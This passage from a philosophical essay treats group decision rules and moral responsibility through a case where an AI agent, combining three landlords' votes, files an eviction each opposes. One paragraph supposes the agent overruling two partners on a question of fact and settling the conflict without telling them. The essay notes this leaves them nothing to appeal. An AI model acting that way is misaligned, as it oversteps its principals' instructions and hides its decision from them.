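Neither procedure is always more accurate. List (2002) shows in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* that when all the conditions for a decision hold, voting on the premises is at least as likely to reach the right result. When one of them fails, as it does for the exempt tenant, voting on the conclusion is at least as likely to do so. Suppose each partner has a 70 percent chance of being right on each question, independently of the other answers, and the exemption is the only reason not to evict. Voting on the premises then leads to a wrongful eviction about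 13 percent of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 6 percent. But if the tenant has no exemption and eviction is justified, voting on the premises leads to a filing 48 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for voting on the conclusion. A group that thinks a wrongful eviction is much worse than a missed one therefore has a reason to vote on the conclusion.

Groups often decide questions one at a time because the questions arise at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes to cut taxes in January and to raise defense spending in June. By September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes may already have settled the matter. If the partners voted on eviction first, they would reject it. If they then accepted that the arrears were serious and the notice valid, they would have to conclude that the tenant was exempt, even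 though A and B think otherwise. If they had left the notice until last, they would have had to conclude that it was invalid. An agent that holds its principals to instructions they gave months earlier could also reach results that depend on the order in which they decided things.

List and Pettit suggest that a group could give someone the final say only when its votes conflict, and let members appeal. A group can also require more than a bare majority. If it votes on *k* propositions, counting the conclusion, and accepts only those supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members, its views will be consistent. The three partners have four propositions, so each needs the support of more than three-quarters of them, which means all three must agree. They would accept only that they should not evict. Larger groups that adopted such a rule might rarely decide anything.

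The remaining option is to give up universal domain and hope that the troublesome answers do not occur. List proved that majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The group then adopts the views of the person in the middle. The three partners cannot form such a line because each is alone in saying no to one question, so all three would have to stand at one of its two ends. Discussion might bring their views closer together, though List and Pettit cite doubts about whether it reliably does.

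Any partner could also have prevented the eviction by lying. If A had said that the notice was invalid, as B sincerely did, the vote on that question would have failed and the agent would not have filed. Dietrich and List prove that, when at least three questions constrain one another, such opportunities exist under every rule that always gives consistent results, accepts any consistent set of answers, treats people equally and is neutral between competing views. Exploiting one usually requires a good guess about how the others will vote.

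### How often it happens

*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) notes that little is known about how often the paradox occurs in practice. Most of the available figures come from models. In List's model, people vote on two conditions and a conclusion, and each person is equally likely to hold any consistent set of views. The majority's verdicts contradict each other 9.4 percent of the time in a group of three and 21.6 percent in a group of eleven, approaching 25 percent as the group grows.

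With three people and three conditions, there are 512 equally likely combinations of answers. In 42 of them, or 8.2 percent, all the conditions pass while a majority opposes the conclusion. Only 6 of the 512, or 1.2 percent, resemble the eviction, with nobody in favor. A group should therefore reach a conclusion that every member opposes much less often than one that most members oppose.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that all views are equally likely. In the two-condition case, if the chance that a person accepts both conditions rises from 25 to 26 percent and the chance of rejecting both falls to 24 percent, the risk for 1,501 people is 61 percent, and it approaches certainty in larger groups. A small shift the other way makes the risk approach zero. The risk also falls sharply when a person who is right about one question tends to be right about the others.

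Large groups are at particular risk when all the conditions hold and people are only moderately reliable. With three conditions, that means each person is right between 50 and about 79 percent of the time. If one of the conditions fails, a large group of people who are better than chance will usually notice, and the contradiction becomes rare. So a wrongful eviction like the tenant's is mainly a danger in small groups, where two people can easily make the same mistake.

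Real votes provide limited evidence. List cites a study of a 1990 California referendum in which voters accepted two related environmental propositions and rejected a third. Fewer than 6 percent of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. Voters would probably have rejected the package as a whole, but they did not contradict themselves, because nobody asked them about it.

### When an AI combines the answers

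An agent that receives the partners' answers could apply their rule literally, report the conflict or try to repair it. If it applies the rule literally, it counts the votes and files. In that case, the important decision was made earlier, by whoever chose to have the partners vote on reasons. That may have been the partners themselves, or an operator who set up the same form for hundreds of landlords. A human manager with the same instructions might well have called the partners to ask whether they meant it.

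The agent could return the decision to the partners by telling them that their answers add up to an eviction each of them opposes, then waiting. They could then take a "metavote" on which method should settle the case, as Kornhauser and Sager recommend for courts in *The One and the Many* (1993). Kornhauser and Sager suggest that judges first discuss, among other things, whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it and how serious the consequences are. Here the tenant could lose a home if the decision is mistaken, while a delay would cost the partners some rent. The discussion might also give C a chance to explain the exemption.

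The agent can report a conflict only if it sees each partner's answers. Suppose the voting software passes on only the totals, 2–1 on every question. The totals would be the same if A had answered no to every question and B and C had answered yes, but then two of the three partners would favor eviction. Even a highly intelligent agent could not distinguish these cases from the totals alone.

If the agent repairs the conflict, it has to decide which of the partners' judgments to set aside. A formula can do part of this. Dietrich and List discuss *distance-based rules*, which choose the consistent set of answers that differs least, in total, from what the individuals said. In the eviction case, whoever chooses which columns of the table the formula counts also determines whether the agent files. If it counts all four, adopting any one partner's answers produces four disagreements with the others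 and answering yes to everything produces six, so the agent does not file, though the formula leaves a three-way tie over the reason. If it counts only the three questions, answering yes to everything produces three disagreements and adopting any one partner's answers still produces four, so the agent files.

The agent could also use its own judgment. It might look up the tenant's records, find the exemption and refuse to file. That would be the right result, but the agent would have overruled A and B on a question of fact, and in another case it might overrule two partners who were correct. It resembles List and Pettit's appointed decision-maker, whose power is easier to accept because members can appeal. If the agent settles the conflict without telling the partners, they won't know there is anything to appeal.

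## Does the decision rule leave anyone responsible?

If the tenant was exempt, the partners have wrongly taken someone to court over their home, and each partner can say that their own answers were against it. In 2007 Philip Pettit argued that people in this position may all have an excuse. In his example of the workers and the safety device, the sacrifice is approved and the spouses of the less well-off workers complain that it is unfair. Every worker can reply that they were against it and could not have foreseen the procedure's result. Pettit concluded that the spouses can blame only the company as a whole. He thought that if they could not, people could use groups to do things for which nobody would be held responsible. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) still treats the case as a prominent example of the problem.

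The partners would have trouble pleading ignorance of the procedure, because they gave the agent its rule. They knew it would count the answers to each question separately, even if they did not know each other's answers. Someone who fills in an operator's form without knowing how the software combines the answers has a better excuse. The partners' remaining plea is that they opposed the eviction.

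### Contributing when one could have avoided it

A person can oppose an outcome without doing what they could to avoid it. Braham and van Hees (2009) use this point to answer Pettit in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. They hold that someone is responsible for an outcome if they acted autonomously, their action was one of its causes, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a cause.

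The usual test of causation gives odd results when more people contribute than the outcome needs. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have managed it. The jogger would still have got free if any one of them had not helped, so on the usual test none of them caused the rescue. Braham and van Hees instead use the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). On this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that act. Any two of the walkers form such a set, so all three caused the rescue.

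The three partners' ballots were together enough for the filing, but no two of them were, because the third partner could have voted no on a question that had only two supporters. Each partner is therefore a cause. Each would also be a cause if all three had voted yes on everything. No partner could then have changed the result alone, but any two ballots would have been enough, and every ballot belongs to such a pair.

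Braham and van Hees compare a person's options by their *avoidance potential*, which is roughly how likely the person is to avoid being a cause of the outcome if they choose that option, given what they can expect of the others. Suppose A thinks the 64 possible combinations of answers from B and C are equally likely. With the answers A actually gave, A would be a cause of an eviction in 8 of these cases. If A said no to all three questions, A would never be a cause of one, since a no cannot help a filing to pass. The same goes for B and C. All three are responsible because each had a better way to avoid contributing and did not take it.

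The condition is about avoiding a contribution to an outcome, which may be possible even when avoiding the outcome is not. If two snipers shoot the same victim and the second would have fired anyway, the first could not have saved the victim by holding fire. But the first could have avoided being one of the killers, and is responsible for not doing so.

### Is it reasonable to expect people to vote insincerely?

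This reply to Pettit works only if voting no on everything was reasonable. Braham and van Hees need a requirement like this because if a driver gives up a car under threat of death and the thief then uses it in a robbery, we do not blame the driver for the robbery. To vote that way, C would have had to say that the arrears were minor and the notice defective while believing neither. If we cannot reasonably expect that of C, then C had no acceptable alternative. If the same is true of A and B, Pettit is right about this case.

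Braham and van Hees accept that the answer depends on what people are voting about. Insincere voting may well be acceptable when the disagreement is about values or interests, as when someone abandons a favorite candidate who is unlikely to win. They are more hesitant to accept it on questions of fact, especially if the voters were chosen as experts. The partners' questions are mostly factual. If they all answered no to everything to avoid responsibility, the agent would never file, however large the arrears, and they would all be responsible for that instead.

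A lie may still be reasonable if it prevents a serious wrong. C believed that the law protected the tenant. If C had known how A and B would vote, a false answer about the notice would have kept a protected tenant out of court. A, by contrast, thought only that the arrears were too small. But no partner knew the others' answers, so none had a particular reason to think a lie was necessary.

We can fault A and B without expecting anyone to lie. Braham and van Hees mention an argument by the philosopher Frank Hindriks that stating the truth is always an acceptable option, so we can hold people to account for mistaken answers, even sincere ones. A and B both said that no exemption applied, and a correct answer from either would have stopped the filing. C answered that question correctly. Blaming only A and B seems fairer than holding all three responsible, at least if A and B could have found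 the exemption by opening the tenant's file. The argument does not help when people vote on matters of value, where there may be no mistake to point to.

The form's design also matters, because three yes-or-no boxes leave no room for comments. If the agent accepted comments, any partner could have written "don't file until I have seen the others' answers", which would be honest and take little effort. Pettit's excuse would then fail whether or not lying is acceptable.

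In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees use the term *normative void* for a void that depends on a ban on insincere voting. In an *epistemic void*, people have a justified but false belief that their votes cannot contribute to the outcome. For example, if B and C had both assured A that the arrears were trivial, A might have been certain that the filing would fail. For nobody to be responsible, all three would need a belief like this, which Braham and van Hees think is too peculiar to worry about in committees. It may be less rare among people who instruct an AI without seeing each other's messages, though few of them could justify being certain.

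### Rules that can defeat everyone's best efforts

Some rules can leave nobody responsible, even if people may vote however they like. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) study procedures in which a group settles several yes-or-no questions by counting votes, and a fixed *decision function* turns the group's answers into a decision. They assume that the voters know the procedure but don't know how the others will vote, or even how likely they are to vote one way or the other.

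Without probabilities, the voters cannot calculate an avoidance potential, so Duijf and Van De Putte compare ballots directly. One ballot is better than another for avoiding a decision if it avoids the decision in every situation where the other does, and in at least one more. A person is responsible for a decision if they could have cast a better ballot for avoiding it. A void occurs when the group makes a decision even though no one could have cast a better ballot for avoiding it.

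By this standard, the partners' rule always leaves someone responsible for an eviction. Voting no on all three questions is the best ballot for avoiding one, and the agent can file only if some partners voted yes on at least one question, so those partners could have done more to avoid it.

In one of the paper's examples of a void, three experts advise a government on a farm policy. They vote on whether the policy would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether the country needs a surplus. The government adopts the policy if it would not create inequality and the other two answers match, so that the policy produces a surplus exactly when the country needs one. All three experts answer that the policy would not create inequality and would produce a surplus, but that the country does not need one, so the government rejects the policy.

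Suppose the policy was good. We can check whether an expert could have done more to avoid its rejection by comparing their ballot with the alternatives in two situations they could not rule out. In both, the other experts agree that there would be no inequality.

| How the other two answer on surplus and need | Surplus, no need (actual ballot) | No surplus, no need | Surplus and need | No surplus, but need |
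|---|---|---|---|---|
| One says yes to both, the other says no surplus but need | Adopt | Reject | Adopt | Reject |
| One says no to both, the other says no surplus but need | Adopt | Adopt | Reject | Reject |

Every alternative ballot would have led to rejection in at least one situation where the actual ballot would have led to adoption. Saying that the policy would create inequality could only have counted against it. None of the experts had a better ballot available, so none of them is responsible.

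People might well give an AI agent a rule with the same weakness. Suppose the partners tell their agent to file if all three conditions pass, to drop the matter if none do, and otherwise to refer it back to them. Each yes can move the group toward a referral or away from one, depending on the other answers, so no ballot is better than any other for avoiding a referral. By this standard, nobody is responsible for any harm the delay causes.

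Both examples go wrong because the same answer can count for a decision in one situation and against it in another. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that voids cannot arise if the decision function is *monotonic*, which for these procedures means that each answer only counts in one direction. With a monotonic function, the best way to avoid a decision is to give the answer that counts against it on every question that matters. If everyone did this, the answers would be as unfavorable to the decision as possible, so a group that still made the decision would make it whatever anyone answered. Unless the outcome is fixed in this way, whenever the group makes the decision, someone must have passed up a ballot that was better for avoiding it.

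An operator can check this by reading the rule, without predicting how anyone will vote. Monotonicity guarantees that a rule has no voids, but some rules without it have none either. A rule can also be free of voids for one decision but not for another. The farm procedure, for example, always leaves someone responsible for adopting a policy but can leave nobody responsible for rejecting one. Duijf and Van De Putte also show that if a group decides every question by simple majority and its rule is free of voids, most of its members are responsible for whatever it decides. Their theorems do not cover procedures that require unanimity on a question.

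### When there are more than two options

An agent often has more options than acting or not acting. Suppose the partners vote on whether to evict the tenant, sue for the arrears or do nothing, and A's vote breaks ties. A votes to evict, B to sue and C to do nothing, so the agent files for eviction. Braham and van Hees discuss an example with the same structure, involving a hiring committee.

B did not want an eviction, but B's vote helped ensure that the tenant would face a lawsuit of some kind, and B could have voted to do nothing. So B is responsible for the partners going to court, but not for their choosing eviction. C is not responsible for their going to court, but C's vote helped defeat the plan to sue for the money, so C is responsible for its defeat. Only A is responsible for every feature of the outcome. Braham and van Hees call responsibility *fragmented* when people are responsible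 for different features of an outcome.

They prove that if a procedure with at least three possible outcomes never produces a void and never fragments responsibility, it must have a dictator, meaning one person who can force any outcome. The proof starts from the observation that, without voids or fragmentation, anyone responsible for one feature of an outcome is responsible for all of them. Someone who does the most they can for an outcome x cannot be responsible for x not happening. So if everyone does the most they can for x, the outcome must be x, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for x not happening.

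Suppose the smallest group that can force x by backing it together has several members. If one of them backs y instead, while the others still back x and everyone outside the group backs z, one side must win. Braham and van Hees show that the winning side must be able to force its choice against any opposition. The outsiders can't do this, because the group can force x. The remaining members can't either, because they would then be a smaller group that could force x. So the member who broke away wins, and can force y alone. A similar step shows that this person can also force x alone, which contradicts the assumption that forcing x took several people. Each outcome therefore has someone who can force it alone, and it must be the same person for every outcome, because two people can't have the power to force different outcomes.

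The theorem does not apply to the original vote on eviction, because that vote has only two possible outcomes and so only one feature to be responsible for. This is why the partners' rule can avoid voids without a dictator. Where the theorem does apply, it shows only that some combination of votes would produce a void or fragmentation, not that such a combination is likely.

Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids or a dictator, but they think it has drawbacks. Fragmentation makes it harder to say who owes what to the victim, a matter of degree that needs its own discussion. It can also make people responsible for outcomes that conflict with their values. In the 2000 US presidential election, people in Florida and New Hampshire who voted for the left-wing candidate Ralph Nader became responsible for George W. Bush's victory, which most of them did not want, because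 they could have voted for Al Gore. But if they had voted for Gore, they would have been responsible for Nader's defeat.

### When people are supposed to cooperate

So far, each person has asked what they could do on their own about the outcome. Partners in a business are supposed to cooperate, which means asking what the group should do and then doing their part. A partner who thinks only of their own position when the task calls for cooperation may be at fault for that alone.

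People who do cooperate can still fail because they disagree about the facts. Whoever was mistaken is the obvious person to blame, unless the mistaken belief was justified. If A and B relied on a lawyer's letter that wrongly said the tenant had no exemption, perhaps neither is to blame.

They can also agree on everything and still fail to coordinate. In an example from Braham and van Hees, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, and they go to different places that were equally likely. Neither had an option that was less likely to fail, so nobody is responsible. Two colleagues who share an AI assistant could have the same problem if exactly one of them needs to submit an order and they have no way of settling who. Agreeing in advance would remove the responsibility void, since anyone who departed from the agreement would be at fault. The assistant could often remove it too, by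 showing each colleague what the other had already sent.

### Could anyone have guaranteed a different result?

Naumov and Tao use a stricter test, under which a person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. None of the partners had such a strategy. If A had voted no on everything, B and C could still have carried all three questions. So nobody is responsible for the eviction under this strategy test, while all three partners are responsible under the avoidance test, provided they could reasonably have voted insincerely.

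The test applies to any process that ends in a yes or a no, including one with several steps. In the simplest version, everyone knows what has happened at earlier steps. Naumov and Tao call a person a dictator at some point in the process if, from there, that person can guarantee whichever outcome they choose. A process is an *elected dictatorship* if every path through it includes a point at which someone is a dictator. The dictator can differ from path to path, because what people do at earlier steps can determine who gets this power. The theorem is that a process is free of gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

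If every path through a process has a dictator, there is no gap, because a person who could guarantee either result could have guaranteed the one that did not happen. Conversely, suppose that a process has no gaps but one path through it has no dictator. Someone is responsible for the result at the end of that path, so at some point on it someone could guarantee a result. Suppose that at the earliest such point A can guarantee a yes. A cannot also guarantee a no, or A would be a dictator, and nobody else can guarantee a no while A can guarantee a yes. If A now follows the strategy for a yes, the process can always continue without A ever gaining the power to guarantee a no. It then ends in a yes that nobody could rule out at any point, which is a gap and contradicts the assumption that there are none.

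Some of the test's results are hard to accept. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can decide a question personally but hands it to a committee of three, which votes in secret. Under the test, the dean alone is responsible for whatever the committee decides. That may be fair to the dean, but it is very lenient on the committee members. In another example, two senators vote and the vice president breaks ties. If the senators disagree, the vice president is responsible. If both vote for a cruel law, most people would blame them both, but under the test nobody is responsible, because neither senator could have been sure of stopping it alone.

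Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, point out that a responsibility gap sometimes disappears if people act one after another and can see what the others have done. Suppose the partners had voted in the order A, B, C. Once A had said that the arrears were not serious, B could have blocked the filing by saying the same, and C could still have blocked it at the end. B and C would therefore be responsible and A would not, although only C was right about the exemption. If all three had said yes to everything, again nobody would be responsible, because the matter was settled by the time C voted and neither A nor B could have been sure of stopping it earlier.

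For a small group, an operator can look for gaps by listing every combination of actions, but the list grows exponentially with the number of people. Jiang and Naumov studied processes in which each person acts once, in a fixed order, and a logical formula defines which results are acceptable. Their proof implies that no method can efficiently check all such processes for gaps unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

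The theorem about elected dictatorships also requires that only two outcomes be possible. With three, one person might be able to prevent any single outcome but not guarantee one. That person would always be responsible, so the process would have no responsibility gaps even though it had no dictator.

### Adding a human approver

Many operators would respond to the eviction by requiring a person to approve the agent's actions. Suppose the partners' agent sends every filing that passes the vote to a property manager, who can approve or refuse it. The manager can guarantee either result for each of these filings, so under the strategy test, the manager is responsible for every eviction the agent files and every filing the manager refuses.

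The manager never sees failed proposals. Suppose the agent will repair a faulty boiler only if a majority agrees that it is dangerous, that the repair would work and that the partners can afford it. Two partners say that the boiler is safe, so the proposal fails and carbon monoxide poisons the tenant. Nobody is responsible under the strategy test, because no partner could have guaranteed the repair and the manager had no chance to order it.

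Some real institutions work this way. Jiang and Naumov discuss the many US states in which a petition for clemency from a prisoner facing execution reaches the governor only if a board supports it, and the governor can still refuse. If the board turns down an innocent prisoner, the governor cannot overrule it, but the board could not have guaranteed clemency either. Similarly, in the launch procedure for American nuclear missiles, as Naumov and Tao describe it, the president must give the order and two officers must turn their keys together, so any of them can prevent a launch but none of them can guarantee one.

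Under the avoidance test, the failed repair leaves no responsibility gap, because the partners who called the boiler safe helped defeat the proposal and could have voted for it. When the agent files for eviction, the manager's approval makes the manager responsible too, but it does not excuse the partners, because their votes still helped cause the filing.

The manager's responsibility also depends on what the agent shows them. Naumov and Tao extend their test to cases where people do not know everything that has happened. In these cases, a person must have had a strategy to prevent the outcome and known what it was. If Alice holds out two straws and Bob draws the short one, Bob could have drawn the other, but we cannot blame him, because he did not know which was which. A manager who sees only "File claim 1182? Approve or refuse" knows how to prevent the filing and so is responsible for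 it. But, like Bob, the manager does not know which choice would be a mistake. If the operator wants someone to be responsible for wrongful evictions, not just evictions, the request should include the partners' answers and the tenant's file.

### What depends on the rule and what on the definition

The table gives the verdicts of the two tests, assuming for the avoidance test that insincere voting is acceptable.

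| What happens | Responsible on the strategy test | Responsible on the avoidance test |
|---|---|---|
| The partners vote at the same time and the agent files | Nobody | All three partners |
| They vote in turn and the agent files | B and C | All three partners |
| The vote passes, the manager approves and the agent files | The manager | All three partners and the manager |
| The boiler vote fails and the manager never sees it | Nobody | The partners whose votes defeated it |

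The tests give different results for the same votes under the same rule, so a better rule cannot show which test is right. That depends on whether responsibility requires the power to prevent an outcome or only a reasonable way to avoid contributing to it. The strategy test is too lenient for group votes, because people who unanimously choose to do harm can escape responsibility under it. The avoidance test handles those cases well, but it is harsh on someone like C, whose only sure way to avoid contributing was to lie.

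Once we have chosen a test, the rule determines which outcomes leave someone responsible, and an operator can sometimes choose a rule on which the tests agree for the outcomes that matter most. For evictions, the agent could let any partner veto a filing. Each partner could then prevent a filing without giving a false answer, so on both tests all three would be responsible for any filing that went ahead. In the original case, all three would presumably have used the veto. However, no partner could guarantee a filing, so on the strategy test nobody would be responsible if the agent failed to file when it should have. With a dangerous boiler, the harm comes from doing nothing, so the operator should instead let any one partner order the repair.

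## How much responsibility does each person who gave instructions bear?

Under the avoidance test, all three partners can be responsible for the eviction, but it doesn't follow that each bears a third of the responsibility. Some technical proposals do treat responsibility as a fixed total to be divided. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes giving each party involved in deploying an agent a weight between 0 and 1 for a harm. Institutions that could have prevented or absorbed the harm carry the remainder, so the total is always 1.

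### Is there a fixed amount to divide?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that an outcome does not come with a fixed amount of responsibility to be divided among the people involved. Alex Kaiserman has since named the opposite view, that more responsibility for one person leaves less for the others, the "pie fallacy". Suppose an assassin shoots someone dead and is fully responsible for the death. Now add a second assassin who fires at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed. The first assassin did the same thing, with the same control and knowledge, so it is hard to see how the second could make the first less responsible. Both are fully responsible, and if we added up their responsibility, the total would be twice that of the lone assassin.

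Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about a variant in which the victim would survive one assassin's bullet but not both. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is still fully responsible, because the result of any act depends on outside conditions, such as there being no wall in the way. Kaiserman thinks each shot only partly caused the death, which makes each assassin less responsible for it, though perhaps no less blameworthy. On this view, an assassin's responsibility would be reduced just as much if the other bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf and went off, rather than from another person.

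The eviction resembles this variant, because the agent needed all three ballots. Kaiserman's view therefore implies that each partner is less responsible than a sole owner who ordered the same eviction, while Zimmerman's implies that each is no less responsible. Neither view gives us a reason to expect the partners' degrees of responsibility to add up to 1.

Dividing responsibility by the number of people can also lead someone to choose badly. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that you could join three others and use your combined weight to lift a hundred miners out of a flooding shaft. Or you could go elsewhere and save ten people alone, in which case someone else will take your place. If you count only your share of the lives saved, joining the others counts as saving 25 people and going elsewhere counts as saving ten. But the miners will be saved either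 way, and if you join, the other ten people will die.

If blame shrank as groups grew, an operator could reduce everyone's blame by collecting more signatures. A cruel law that needed a hundred approvals would leave each supporter with 1 percent of the blame. Compensation is different because the tenant's losses are a fixed sum. If they come to $9,000, the three partners might each pay $3,000, even if each is fully to blame. A formula whose weights add up to 1 makes more sense for splitting that payment than for measuring blame.

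### How close each person came to deciding the outcome

Some measures of responsibility have no fixed total. In 2004 the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed one that depends on how close a person's contribution came to being pivotal, meaning that changing it alone would have changed the outcome. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the contribution pivotal, the person's degree of responsibility is

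1/(*k* + 1).

If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one voter could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, any of the six could have changed the result by switching, so each has a degree of 1. The five who voted the other way did not cause the victory, so their degree is 0.

Each partner in the eviction case was pivotal, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the three degrees add up to 3. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later account of the same theory, notes that these degrees do not behave like probabilities, even though they lie between 0 and 1.

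Suppose instead that the partners had all wanted the tenant out and said yes to everything. No partner's ballot could then have changed the outcome unless one other partner changed an answer first, so each partner's degree would be 1/2. Three people eager to evict would score half as much as three people who opposed it, so the measure isn't tracking blame here. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

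Chockler and Halpern were also unsure about close votes. Someone who wins a vote by 1 to 0 and someone on the winning side of a 100 to 99 vote both have a degree of responsibility of 1, yet the second person might say that there were plenty of others to blame. They thought a better measure might reflect that feeling. Kaiserman regards the feeling as an example of the pie fallacy.

### Voting power before and after the vote

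The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power in 1954 whose shares do add up to 1. Suppose that in a small DAO, Dana holds four tokens, Eli two and Fay one, and a proposal needs five tokens to pass. If they come out in favor one at a time, whoever brings the total to at least five is pivotal. A member's power is the fraction of all possible orderings in which that member is pivotal.

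| Order of support | Running total | Who is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, Eli, Fay | 4, 6, 7 | Eli |
| Dana, Fay, Eli | 4, 5, 7 | Fay |
| Eli, Dana, Fay | 2, 6, 7 | Dana |
| Eli, Fay, Dana | 2, 3, 7 | Dana |
| Fay, Dana, Eli | 1, 5, 7 | Dana |
| Fay, Eli, Dana | 1, 3, 7 | Dana |

Dana's share is 2/3, and Eli and Fay have 1/6 each. Eli has twice as many tokens as Fay but no more power, because Dana can pass a proposal with either of them, and they can't pass one without Dana.

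These shares come from the rule and the token holdings, so anyone can calculate them before a vote, and they stay the same whatever people then do. If Dana and Fay pass a harmful proposal, Eli still has 1/6 of the power even though Eli voted against it. If Fay persuaded Dana with a forged report, Fay is more to blame than Dana. Power can still affect what we expect of people. Since nothing passes without Dana, Dana has a stronger reason than the others to read each proposal carefully.

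The same averaging can apply to what people actually did. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) imagine two self-driving vehicles that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. The first would have had an 80 percent chance of stopping if it had braked, and the second a 40 percent chance. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have fallen to 12 percent, which leaves a reduction of 88 percentage points to divide between them.

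The first vehicle raised the risk by not braking, from 12 to 60 percent assuming the other braked and from 20 to 100 percent assuming it did not, for an average increase of 64 percentage points. The second vehicle's increases are 8 and 40 points, for an average of 24. The vehicle that was better able to prevent the crash gets the larger share. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalize moral responsibility, though they hope the method could contribute to that.

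We can apply this method to the partners if we assume that anyone whose ballot we set aside would have voted no on everything. The table compares the results with Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility.

| How the partners voted | Degree of responsibility | Averaged share |
|---|---|---|
| As in the eviction case | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| All three said yes to everything | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
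| B and C said yes to everything, A said no to everything | B and C 1 each, A 0 | B and C 1/2 each, A 0 |

Both measures give the same result for C as for A and B in the eviction case, although only C was right about the exemption. They are based on the effects of the ballots and leave out the partners' reasons for filling them in as they did.

Averaging also has a flaw if the aim is to encourage good conduct. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) examines how to divide blame when a group of agents falls short of the best result it could have achieved together. It shows that averaging over orderings can give an agent more blame for doing better, even when the others behave as before. A related method, the Banzhaf index, can assign more blame in total than the group's shortfall. The paper's own method avoids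 both problems but leaves some of the shortfall unassigned.

They also propose that nobody should get extra blame just because investigators are unsure what that person did. This matters when an agent keeps poor records. If the partners' software had kept only the totals, an investigator could not tell which partner denied the exemption, and should not blame C as though C had done so.

### What each person could have expected to change

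To distinguish A from C, a measure has to consider what each of them could reasonably have done instead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare a person's action with each alternative and ask two questions. How much less likely would the alternative have made the bad outcome? And how much more would it have cost the person? If the alternative would have lowered the probability by *d* at an extra cost of *c*, then blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

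*d* × (*N* − *c*)/*N*.

Whoever applies the formula chooses the number *N*, which must be larger than any of the costs, to reflect how much costs should excuse. A person's overall score is the highest score that any alternative gives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying, *d* is 1, but the cost is so high that Bob's score can be close to 0.

Suppose again that each partner considers all 64 combinations of the others' answers equally likely. A's ballot then gave the agent a 9 in 64 chance of filing. If A had opened the tenant's file and truthfully reported the exemption, the chance would have been 3 in 64. Opening a file costs almost nothing, so A's score is the difference, 6/64, or about 0.09. B's score is the same. C's ballot also gave a 9 in 64 chance, but C had already told the truth about the exemption. C could have lowered the chance to 1 in 64 by lying and saying no to everything.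 If we set the cost of lying at half of *N*, C's score is 4/64, or about 0.06. If we set it almost as high as *N*, C's score is close to 0. If we set it at zero, all three partners score 8/64.

The formula shows how much the scores depend on whether C should have lied, but we can't use it to decide that question. A and B score at least 6/64 either way. The scores are all low because, on these assumptions, a filing was unlikely to begin with.

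Individual blame scores can also be low when the outcome is almost certain. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die out. No fisherman could have expected to make a difference alone, so each scores close to 0, although the group seems clearly to blame.

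Friedenberg and Halpern base a group's blame on what it could have done and how hard it would have been to organize. A group of fishermen who overfish has little blame if they share no language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members using Shapley's averaging, because it is the only method that makes the shares add up to the group's blame, ignores people's names, and never gives someone a smaller share for contributing more to the blame of every possible subgroup.

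If the shares must add up, responsibility is again a total to be divided, though the total now depends on what the group could have done. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that the philosopher David Cooper would probably object. Cooper compared some group wrongs to a stew whose flavor comes from how the ingredients combine, so no definite part of it can be credited to any one ingredient. In the eviction case, the agent would not have filed if any one of the partners' ballots had been missing, so there may be no answer to how much of the filing B's ballot produced, but we could still ask how badly B behaved.

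### When are A and B more to blame than C?

A and B were mistaken about the exemption, and whether that makes them more blameworthy than C depends first on what they should have known. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug, believing it is safe, without reading the warnings that came with it. They would judge the doctor by what the doctor would have believed after reading the warnings. A and B are in the same position if the exemption was in a file that all three partners were supposed to read.

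But perhaps the tenant had told only C about it, over the phone. A and B would then have made a reasonable mistake, while C knew that the law protected the tenant and that the others might not know this. In that case C may be the most blameworthy of the three, despite having given the only correct answer on the form, because C could also have called A and B and told them.

A person's responsibility depends on how careful they were, as well as on what they knew. If A read the file and misunderstood a badly worded clause, A is less at fault than someone who ticked every box to clear a notification. Their ballots would be identical, so if the agent recorded only the answers, an investigator could not tell which of them had been careful.

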